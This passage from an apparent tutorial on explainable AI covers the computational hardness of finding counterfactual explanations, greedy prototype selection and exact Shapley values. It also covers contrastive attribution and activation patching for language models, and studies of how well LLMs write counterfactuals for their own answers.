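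Sparse counterfactuals rely on the assumptions that changing a few features is enough and that those features can change while the others stay fixed. The second assumption becomes less realistic as the number of correlated features grows. If the applicant at (0, 0) raises her income alone by 1, her new income is 2.3 standard deviations from what her savings predict. If the lender records 100 features that all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the same change puts her income 3.1 standard deviations from what the other 99 predict. Strictly enforcing sparsity also leaves fewer features to change, so people may have less diverse counterfactuals to choose from, as Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*. Their method learns how likely each feature should be to change. Without that step, it still produced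 diverse counterfactuals, but they changed many more features.

### Attributions suffer too

SHAP with marginal fillers doesn't require distances or densities, but d features have 2^d subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and 10³⁰ for 100. Linear models have a formula that avoids this, but for most models Kernel SHAP can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

LIME weights its samples by distance, so concentration affects it directly. With 100 features and standard normal noise, the squared distance of a sample from the original averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the kernel width σ is 1, a sample whose squared distance is one standard deviation smaller than another's gets about a million times the weight, so a few samples determine the explanation. If σ is 10, 95% of the weights are between 0.27 and 0.48, and the explanation is hardly local.

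More features also make SHAP's hybrids less realistic. With two features, each hybrid was about 4,500 times less likely than the customer. If the lender recorded a second pair of features that behaved the same way and were independent of the first, a hybrid that split both pairs would be about 20 million times less likely.

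## Why the best explanation can be NP-hard to find

Most counterfactual methods look for the closest input with the desired output, but few are guaranteed to find it. Complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, explains why that guarantee is hard to give.

Suppose a lender records 100 yes/no features and wants to know whether changing at most ten of them would get a refused applicant approved. Checking one set of changes takes a single run of the model, but there are about 1.9 × 10¹³ possible sets, and trying them all at a million runs per second would take over seven months.

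A yes/no problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². It is in NP if an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. The lender's question is in NP because the evidence is a changed application, which the lender can check by counting the changes and running the model. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

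A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The usual proof of hardness is a reduction, which quickly translates a problem known to be NP-hard into the new one. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, although many cases may be easy.

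### A network that encodes a logic puzzle

Many of these proofs use 3-SAT as the known hard problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions on 0/1 variables, and the task is to find values that make at least one condition true in every clause. For example, the clause (a or not-b or c) fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, translate such puzzles into neural networks. The networks consist of ReLU units, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, each clause gets one unit. The unit for the example is

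ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

Each true condition subtracts 1, so the unit outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network adds up these outputs, so the total is the number of failed clauses. Suppose the lender approves an application only when this total is 0. The table shows an applicant who starts at (0, 1, 0) and what happens if she changes one feature.

| Input (a, b, c) | a or not-b or c | not-a or not-b or c | a or b or c | Total | Decision |
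|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refused |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refused |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approved |

Changing a or b satisfies the first clause but violates another. With three variables she can try every combination, but with hundreds of variables and clauses, such conflicts can be very hard to resolve. The approved applications are exactly the solutions of the puzzle. An algorithm that quickly found a valid counterfactual for every network of this kind would therefore solve 3-SAT, so finding any valid counterfactual can be NP-hard, even if it doesn't have to be the closest.

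*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves a similar result for classifiers written as logical formulas with n yes/no features. It also shows that one can find a valid counterfactual with n calls to a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT. The lender can fix the features one at a time, using the solver each time to check whether an approved application with the values chosen so far exists.

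The closest counterfactual is hard to verify as well as to find. An applicant can confirm that a counterfactual is valid by running the model once. She can refute the claim that it is the closest by finding one closer counterfactual, but to confirm the claim she must show that no closer one exists. The same paper proves that this problem is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution.

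### Which models are easy

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for different models. Nearly all assume yes/no features, except where the table says otherwise.

| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear model with a cut-off (perceptron) | in P |
| Decision tree | in P |
| Monotonic model | in P |
| Nearest neighbours, continuous features, straight-line distance | in P for a fixed number of neighbours |
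| Nearest neighbours, continuous features, Manhattan distance | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes/no features | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Several linear models voting together | NP-complete |
| Random forest or other sum of trees | NP-hard |

The linear case is easy because the features don't interact. The lender works out how much each change would raise the applicant's score, then makes the largest ones first until she passes. In a decision tree, each leaf that leads to approval has a list of conditions, so the lender counts the conditions the applicant fails for each of these leaves and picks the leaf with the fewest. This method doesn't work for a forest, because its output depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Artelt and colleagues encode a logic puzzle in a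 forest by giving each clause its own small tree.

For a monotonic model, the lender can set every feature to its most favourable value and then undo the changes one at a time, keeping only those needed for approval. With 100 features, this takes at most 101 runs of the model. The result contains no unnecessary change, although a different counterfactual might have fewer changes. Listing every such counterfactual is NP-complete even for monotonic models, which is a drawback if the applicant wants to see all her options.

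Barceló and colleagues provide the results for nearest neighbours, which classify an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. When k = 1 and we measure straight-line distance, the points closer to one approved customer than to one refused applicant lie on one side of a flat boundary. The points closer to that customer than to any refused applicant therefore form a convex region, and finding the nearest point of such a region is easy. The lender repeats this for each approved customer and keeps the best result. For larger k, it has to consider groups of customers, and the time grows as a power of the data size, with an exponent that rises with k. Barceló and colleagues show that, under widely believed assumptions, no algorithm avoids this growth.

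Under Manhattan distance, the regions are no longer convex. For example, (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 2) are each as close to (0, 0) as to (2, 1), but their midpoint, (1, 1), is closer to (2, 1). The problem becomes NP-complete. Wachter and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance for getting sparse counterfactuals, so a lender with a nearest-neighbour model may have to choose between sparsity and an efficient method guaranteed to find the best explanation.

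"Even if" explanations can be harder still. One version requires finding the smallest set of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take, as in "you would have been refused even if everything except your income had been different". For a ReLU network, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. Even checking a proposed set is hard, because every combination of values for the other features must give the same output.

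### A plausibility check can make an easy model hard

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a counterfactual must also pass a test for being realistic. The test is a second classifier that accepts inputs that seem to come from the data distribution and rejects the rest. Without this test, finding the closest counterfactual for a linear model is in P. The problem becomes NP-complete if the features are binary and the test is a linear classifier. It is also NP-complete if the test is a ReLU network.

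The proof for two linear models uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Suppose an applicant can make five changes, which add 12, 19, 27, 34 and 45 to her score, and the lender approves anyone who gains at least 80. Without the test, she makes the three largest changes. If the test rejects any gain above 80, she has to gain exactly 80, and the only way is 19 + 27 + 34. Starting with the largest changes no longer works, because 45 + 34 = 79 and any further change takes her above 80.

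With five possible changes she has only 32 combinations to try, but each additional change doubles that number. The difficulty also depends on the size of the weights. If they are all small whole numbers, the lender can quickly build a table of reachable totals, one change at a time. The worst cases need weights with many digits, so NP-hardness is a weak reason to expect trouble with a simple points-based scorecard.

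Amir and colleagues prove more generally that, for the usual types of model, explaining a model when explanations must pass a plausibility test is at least as hard as explaining the test itself. The test is often more complicated than the model. For example, deciding whether an image is realistic may need a large network even if a small decision tree can tell a 0 from a 1. In such a case, finding the closest plausible counterfactual for the tree is NP-complete.

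Finding the best explanation for a decision tree stays easy if the plausibility test is also a decision tree, because the lender can attach a copy of the test to every approving leaf. If the model has 50 approving leaves and the test has 40 leaves, this adds at most 2,000 leaves. Two linear models don't generally combine into one linear model, but plausibility can still be easy to enforce for a linear model with continuous features, as with Artelt and Hammer's convex density constraints.

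Much less is known about other requirements. Finding a counterfactual that stays valid under a set of changes to a ReLU network is NP-hard. Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for counterfactuals based on causal models, and called this "alarming" because real recourse often depends on causal effects.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

Even a counterfactual that is almost the closest can be hard to find. An algorithm has an approximation factor of c if the counterfactual it returns is never more than c times as far from the input as the closest one. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues, who showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor much below ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons under Manhattan distance. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 6.9, so any polynomial-time algorithm could sometimes return a counterfactual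 roughly seven times as far away as necessary.

The 2026 theorems are much stronger. They concern Wachter's objective, which adds the squared error in the output to the distance from the original input. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

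To see why, suppose the puzzle network's errors have more serious consequences, it has 100 features, and the distance is the number of features changed.

1. Multiply every unit's output by 10,001. Failing even one clause now adds more than 10⁸ to the objective.
2. If the puzzle has a solution, the best possible objective is at most 100, because a solution has no error and changes at most 100 features.
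3. An algorithm with an approximation factor of one million must then return an input whose objective is at most 10⁸.
4. That input can't fail any clause, so the algorithm has solved the puzzle.

A larger multiplier rules out a larger factor. Even an enormous multiplier takes few digits to write, so the factor ruled out can be exponential.

The exponential factor is large because the objective heavily penalises an invalid answer, not because fast methods return counterfactuals exponentially far away. With 100 yes/no features, a valid counterfactual changes between 1 and 100 of them, so it can be at most 100 times as far away as the closest one. The theorems show that finding a valid counterfactual can be hard.

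A lender usually avoids that difficulty by starting from an approved customer on file, as NICE does. But having a valid counterfactual doesn't make it easy to find a close one. Suppose the puzzle network gets 1,000 extra features, all of which the applicant lacks, and it also approves anyone who has them all. Changing all 1,000 is then a known valid counterfactual. If the puzzle has a solution, another counterfactual needs at most 100 changes, so an algorithm guaranteed to make at most nine times the minimum number of changes would have to find a solution to the puzzle.

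One of the theorems' two main limits is that they describe the worst case. Their hard cases are models built from logic puzzles, and they don't show that networks trained on ordinary data are hard to search. The construction for nearest neighbours is especially artificial, because the model averages over as many neighbours as the puzzle has clauses. A puzzle with 200 clauses gives a model with 1,600 training examples that averages over 200 of them, far more than most such models use.

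The theorems are also limited to yes/no features. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, setting all of them to ½ makes each clause's unit compute ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0, so the puzzle network approves that input whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Continuous features don't make the problem easy in general, though, because we could add x − 2·ReLU(x − ½) to the network's output for each feature x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the network would again approve only solutions to the puzzle.

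### What solvers can do in practice

Problems that are hard in theory are often manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues tested this for nearest-neighbour models with k = 1, using two kinds of general-purpose solver. An integer quadratic programming solver minimises a quadratic function, such as a squared distance, when some variables must be whole numbers. A SAT solver can decide whether a counterfactual exists with at most a given number of changes. Repeating this check with different limits, halving the range of possible answers each time, finds the smallest number of changes in about ten checks for an image with 784 pixels.

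They report that, even for the NP-hard problems, they could compute explanations in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. Trying every possibility would be infeasible at that size. In their example, changing 13 pixels turns a handwritten 4 into a 9, and there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 pixels out of 784. Solvers succeed because one contradiction can rule out a huge number of combinations at once. An exact solver that finishes also proves that no closer counterfactual exists.

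We can't infer from these times how exact solvers would perform on a large neural network. Exact solvers are also slower than heuristics, which don't guarantee the best answer. At two minutes each, explaining 30,000 refusals would take 1,000 hours on one machine. The sparse version of NICE, a heuristic, averaged 0.015 seconds per explanation for a neural network, so it would take less than eight minutes to explain them all at that rate.

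Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one, since heuristics often produce useful explanations even when they stop at a local minimum. This seems right for an applicant, because the mathematically closest counterfactual may not be the easiest for her to act on. An auditor needs exact distances more, because Slack and colleagues showed that a lender could hide discrimination by making a heuristic search stop too early for one group. Solving 200 sampled cases exactly, at two minutes each, would take less than seven hours and would prevent this, as long as an exact solver can handle the lender's model.

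### When greedy prototype selection has a guarantee

Prototype methods don't search through hypothetical inputs, but they have to choose a set of real ones. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten prototypes from 1,000 points. Covering as many points as possible with a fixed number of prototypes is NP-hard, and so is finding the best k medoids. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the point that most improves the set, evaluates only about 10,000 candidates to choose ten prototypes from 1,000.

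Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose prototype A covers points 1 to 4, B covers points 1, 2 and 5, and C covers points 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection of two prototypes takes A first and covers five points in total, while B and C together cover all six.

Jitkrittum gives the classic guarantee, which he credits to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978). Greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is 0 for the empty set, never falls when we add a point, and is submodular. A submodular score has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a point to a set helps no more than adding it to a subset of it.

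To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set has m points. Adding all of them to the current set would close the whole gap to the best score, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/m of it. Greedy selection does at least as well at every step, so after m steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the best score, which is always below 1/e. For two prototypes the guarantee is 75% of the best score, and greedy selection reached 83% in the example above. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Gao, 2017) states that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP.

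Counting covered points meets all three conditions, but Bien and Tibshirani's full objective doesn't, because its penalties mean that adding a prototype can lower it. For k-medoids, the guarantee can apply to the reduction in total distance from some starting value, but this doesn't ensure that the final total is close to the best one. If the total starts at 100 and the best medoids would reduce it to 10, achieving 63% of that reduction still leaves about 43, over four times the best total.

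MMD-critic's objective meets the conditions only for some kernels, if at all. Jitkrittum's slides give a sufficient condition under which no two different points among n may have a similarity above

1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

of a point's similarity to itself. For the four numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012, but the kernel in the earlier example gave neighbouring numbers a similarity of 0.61. For 1,000 points the limit is about one billionth. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−D²/2), every pair of points would have to be at least 6.4 units apart.

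Xplique's documentation page *mmd critic* recommends the Gaussian kernel on the grounds that it meets the condition. This is true only if the kernel is narrow enough for the data. Jitkrittum notes that a suitable width exists for any fixed number of points, and asks what happens when that number is very large.

A kernel that narrow would make the prototypes almost meaningless. With similarities below one billionth, each of the 1,000 points is effectively similar only to itself. Any set of ten prototypes then has an objective, 2B − C, of about 0.002 − 0.1 = −0.098, and the best and worst sets differ by only a few billionths. The theorem's conditions also fail even under the cap, because the objective falls at the first step, from 0 for the empty set (by definition) to about −0.998 for a single prototype. MMD-critic's greedy choices may still be good, but the 63% guarantee is not a good reason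 to trust them. In the four-number example, they led to 1 and 6, which tie for the best possible pair, although the similarities were about 50 times too high.

ProtoDash removes the cap on similarities by giving each prototype a weight. Since a weight can be zero, adding a prototype never lowers the best score. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that the score is weakly submodular, meaning that the separate gains from adding several points always add up to at least some positive fraction r of the gain from adding them together. Choosing the best point in full at each step then guarantees 1 − e^(−r) of the best possible score. ProtoDash's faster rule has the guarantee

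1 − e^(−3cr/4C)

where c and C measure the least and the greatest curvature of the objective, and depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, respectively. If r and c/C are both ¼, the slower method guarantees 22% of the best score and ProtoDash only 5%. ProtoDash was almost as accurate as the slower method on the retailer's data, so the gap between these guarantees probably exaggerates the difference between them.

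Unequal weights can favour the majority classes in the data and leave minority classes with poor prototypes. In *UniPROT*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) give every prototype the same weight and minimise the optimal transport distance, which measures how far we would have to move the prototypes' total weight to match the data. They replace this problem with one that has the same best solution but a submodular score, so greedy selection again has a guarantee.

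### Exact Shapley values

How hard it is to compute exact SHAP values depends on the model and on whether we explain its score or its decision. The number of feature sets that SHAP averages over doesn't by itself make the computation hard, since a formula gives the exact values for linear models.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and SHAP's background contains every combination of d yes/no features equally often. SHAP scores add up to the classifier's output minus its background average, which here is the proportion of all 2^d possible applications that it approves. Subtracting the sum of the exact scores from the output therefore gives this proportion, and multiplying by 2^d gives the number of applications approved. For the puzzle network, this is the number of solutions to the puzzle. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.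 Counting problems of this kind belong to a class called #P, and the hardest are #P-complete.

Finding the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier takes little more than sorting, but Amir and colleagues list counting the inputs that change its decision as #P-complete. Both tasks are easy for a decision tree. A leaf with three conditions contains exactly one eighth of all applications, so the lender can do the counting by adding up the leaves.

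| Model with yes/no features | Closest counterfactual | Exact Shapley values for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | in P | in P |
| Linear model with a cut-off | in P | as hard as counting approved inputs |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | as hard as counting approved inputs |

Filling in missing features realistically can make the computation harder. Amir and colleagues cite Van den Broeck and colleagues, who found a gap in complexity between data with independent features and data from a naive Bayes model, in which the features are independent only once we know the class.

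Approximate Shapley values are much easier to get than approximate counterfactuals. For each of 10,000 random orders of the features, the lender can draw a random background case, change its features to the applicant's values in that order, and record how much the decision changes when a given feature is changed. Each recorded change is −1, 0 or 1, so the average has a standard error of at most 0.01 however many features there are. Random sampling gives no comparable guarantee for counterfactuals. If the model approves only one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible applications, 10,000 random applications will almost certainly not include it.

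## Contrastive explanations of language models

The lender's models make one of two decisions, so for a refused applicant the foil is approval. But a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and any token it didn't produce could be the foil.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give an example in which the choice of foil matters. GPT-2 continues the words "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions often give the highest score to the last word, "from", which is relevant because it rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also fit after "from", so its high score doesn't explain why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to them. If the foil is "crying", the relevant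 word is "dog", since crying is not typical of dogs. If the foil is "walking", the relevant word is "stop", since people usually want to stop unpleasant things.

### Subtracting the foil's score

Contrastive attribution applies an ordinary attribution method to the difference between two logits, the produced token's minus the foil's. Suppose the words in the prompt add the following amounts to the logits of three verbs (the numbers are invented):

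| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"From" has the highest score for "barking" alone, but it supports all three verbs equally, so it cancels out when we subtract. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If nothing else affects the logits, "barking" leads "crying" by 3, so it is about 20 times (e³) as likely. The thousands of other tokens don't affect this ratio.

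Yin and Neubig made contrastive versions of three methods. All of them work on the embedding of each input token:

- **Gradient norm** measures how sensitive the difference is to small changes in the embedding. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which of the two outputs a word favours.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and the result can be positive or negative.
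- **Erasure** replaces the embedding with zeros and measures how far the difference falls.

If q(t) is the logit of the produced token and q(f) that of the foil, the erasure score of input token i is

[q(t | x) − q(f | x)] − [q(t | x without i) − q(f | x without i)]

Erasure measures the effect of a real change, but needs an extra run of the model for every input token. The gradient methods approximate that effect with much less computation.

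Yin and Neubig tested whether the scores rank the grammatically relevant word highly. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". They averaged the reciprocal of the relevant word's rank, which gives 1 if it always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. For GPT-Neo, a model similar to GPT-2, adding the foil raised erasure's average from 0.64 to 0.71. Random scores averaged 0.59, so there can't have been many words to choose from. When GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability, the contrastive versions had no clear advantage. The test assumes that the model uses the grammatical rule. If it predicted "themselves" for another reason, a correct attribution would score badly.

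They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. With erasure, accuracy was 63.1%, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The gain from the foil was statistically significant but only about 1.5 percentage points, even though choosing between two known tokens is itself a contrastive task.

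A user still has to pick a foil from tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig found that many foils have similar explanations, so picking a type of foil may be enough. When the model produced "he", the foils "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one cluster. GPT-2 often relied on names and other pronouns in the text to choose a pronoun of the right gender. Finding such clusters took 800 million explanations and about 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

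### Replacing words without breaking the sentence

Erasing a word usually leaves an unnatural sentence, such as "Can you stop the from". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, point out that this is a particular problem for models trained only to predict the next token. Masked language models learn to fill gaps in a text, so their training inputs already include placeholders for missing words.

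Their remedy is a second language model, the editor, which fills the gaps with words that fit. To compare this with other replacements, they replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens in each sentence that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, assigned it a lower probability than 99% of real sentences from film reviews.

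| Replacement | Off-distribution, tokens ranked by gradient norm | Ranked by erasure | Ranked by Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Placeholder for a masked word | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |

For a copy of Gemma-2b fine-tuned to classify the reviews, no replacement exceeded 2.3%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that such fine-tuned models are more resilient to altered text. But a sentence full of placeholders is equally unnatural whichever model processes it, so fine-tuning may just have made the model worse at recognising unnatural text, as earlier research they cite suggests.

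Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then used the editor to rank attribution methods:

1. Hide between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each training text, and train the editor to restore them when it sees the text's label.
2. Run the model on a new text. The fact is the label it gives, and the foil is the label with the second-highest logit.
3. Hide the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the foil.
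4. If the model's label doesn't change, hide another 10%, and stop at 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor has to replace, the better the attribution method is supposed to have identified what the model relies on. The table gives the average percentage for four of the six methods, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor and 200 texts from each data set. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories on four topics.

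| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
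| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Gradient norm and erasure were clearly better than a random order for the fine-tuned model on film reviews. For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to how most people use language models, they were only slightly better on film reviews and no better on news. The gaps would probably be larger without the 50% limit, because a text whose label never changed counted as 50%.

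Kernel SHAP did little better than chance, perhaps partly because of how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made it contrastive. They scaled the scores for the fact and the foil to the same length before subtracting. If two words score 6 and 8 for the fact, and 3 and 4 for the foil, their contrastive scores should be 3 and 4. After scaling, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8, so both contrastive scores are zero.

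The protocol can also reward a method for highlighting the wrong word. If a method picks "is" in "The film is good", the editor can replace it with "isn't" and reverse the label, even though "is" had little to do with the original prediction. However, the three editors produced consistent rankings of the attribution methods for both versions of Gemma, while the rankings from deletion and placeholders agreed poorly for the instruction-tuned model. This is a good reason to prefer fluent edits.

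### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Researchers face the same choice of replacements when they alter a model's internal calculations instead of its input. Activation patching measures how much a particular activation, the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, contributes to an output. It takes three runs, illustrated here with invented probabilities:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Can you stop the dog from" and gives "barking" a probability of 30%.
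2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads an altered version, and the probability of "barking" falls to 2%.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the altered version again, but we overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. If the probability rises to 20%, this activation has restored 18 of the 28 lost points.

Repeating the third run for each token and layer gives a map of where the relevant information is.

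In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted the input to locate stored facts by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of some words, but the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any real word. The alternative is to swap in other words that make a natural sentence with a different answer. For example, replacing "dog" with "baby" makes "crying" a likely continuation.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared noise with swaps on ComVE, a task of telling logical statements from illogical ones. Noise made Gemma2-2B-chat give the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task, while a swap made the other answer more probable. Patching after noise may therefore measure how well an activation restores the model's ability to do the task, whereas patching after a swap measures how far the activation moves the model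 from the foil back to the fact.

But using natural inputs doesn't make the patched run natural, because the run combines an activation computed for "dog" with others computed for "baby", much as SHAP combined the customer's income with the applicant's savings. Closely matched inputs should reduce this mismatch but can't remove it.

Yeo and colleagues also compared patching with SHAP on pairs of ComVE statements that differ in only a few words. They counted how often each method gave those words a higher average score than the other words. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases. For SHAP, they report 12% when the model read the logical statement, and 50% in a count that also considers the illogical one. They attribute SHAP's lower results to the unfamiliar word combinations it creates.

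This comparison favours patching, because the swap already builds in which words differ. Yeo and colleagues could have given SHAP the same advantage by using the other statement as its background. Replacing a shared word with itself changes nothing, so every shared word would score zero, and the differing words would account for the whole change in output. The result may therefore reflect the value of a matched foil more than the harm from off-distribution inputs.

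The purpose of these maps is to check the explanations that language models write for their own answers. An explanation gets a high score if similar activations matter for it and for the answer. On a commonsense test, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 39 out of 100 with instruction tuning and 18 without it. However, a counterfactual is easier to check, because an explanation could depend on the same words as the answer and still describe their effect wrongly.

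### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own answer when asked. In a test of this ability, the model answers a question, edits the question so that its answer would change, and then answers the edited question. The last step should take place in a new conversation, where the model can't see which answer it was aiming for.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For sentiment in film reviews, six of the seven produced valid counterfactuals 84% to 99% of the time. For school mathematics problems, none exceeded 13%. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, triples the weight with brownies, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and doubles the total, which makes 16 pounds. A Llama model with 70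 billion parameters had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22, whereas 3.5 would have given 25. When given the new problem, the model answered 26.

The mathematics results partly reflect poor arithmetic, since the models had to answer without writing out their working. They also show why the new conversation matters. When the earlier exchange was left in Mistral-Small's context, its validity on these problems rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the exchange contained the target.

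Validity alone is a weak test, because a model can pass by changing the input far more than necessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured how close the counterfactuals were to the nearest valid one. They used three prediction tasks with two to four features each: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them and find the closest counterfactual with certainty.

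They tested seven models, the newest being OpenAI's o3. When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, the results were usually valid but extreme. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on average they went further than necessary by 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases.

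When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The models found an exact closest counterfactual in 15% of cases on average, up from 3%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. In the lending example, this would be like telling the refused applicant to match the richest customer on file. Then, when she asks for the least she needs, it would be like telling her to aim for (0.4, 0.4), where F would still refuse her.

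Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause:

- **Unstable answers** explain little. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question.
- **Difficulty with distances** can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four points every time, and two other reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time.
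- **Failure to predict their own answers** seems more important. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never asked what it would answer itself, and often wrote about the decision boundary of some other model. Instructions to predict its own answers raised its validity only from 21% to 23%.

Standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in another conversation, so Mayne and colleagues suspect that new training objectives are necessary. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to build training examples by replacing the word that most influences the model's answer with one that suits the second most likely answer. For example, "I hate waking up early" becomes "I love waking up early". Such examples could teach a model which word to change, but they give it little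 practice at judging how much a number has to change.

For now, it is safer to treat a self-written counterfactual as a suggestion, and to run the model on it before relying on it.

### Do larger or newer models do better?

Larger models write valid counterfactuals more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed the model's own answer.

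| Task | Llama 3, 1B | Llama 3, 70B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qwen 2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3% | 82% | 17% | 94% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 22% | 87% | 53% | 94% |

Across all the tests, each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models did better in their tests, but in their results the larger Llama model did better on all six data sets, and the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed.

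The prompts from Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, yet the large models' edits usually worked. This is probably because replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the decision boundary, while a small change to someone's age may not reach it. Nobody knows how close these edits were to the smallest that would have worked, because there are too many possible texts to check.

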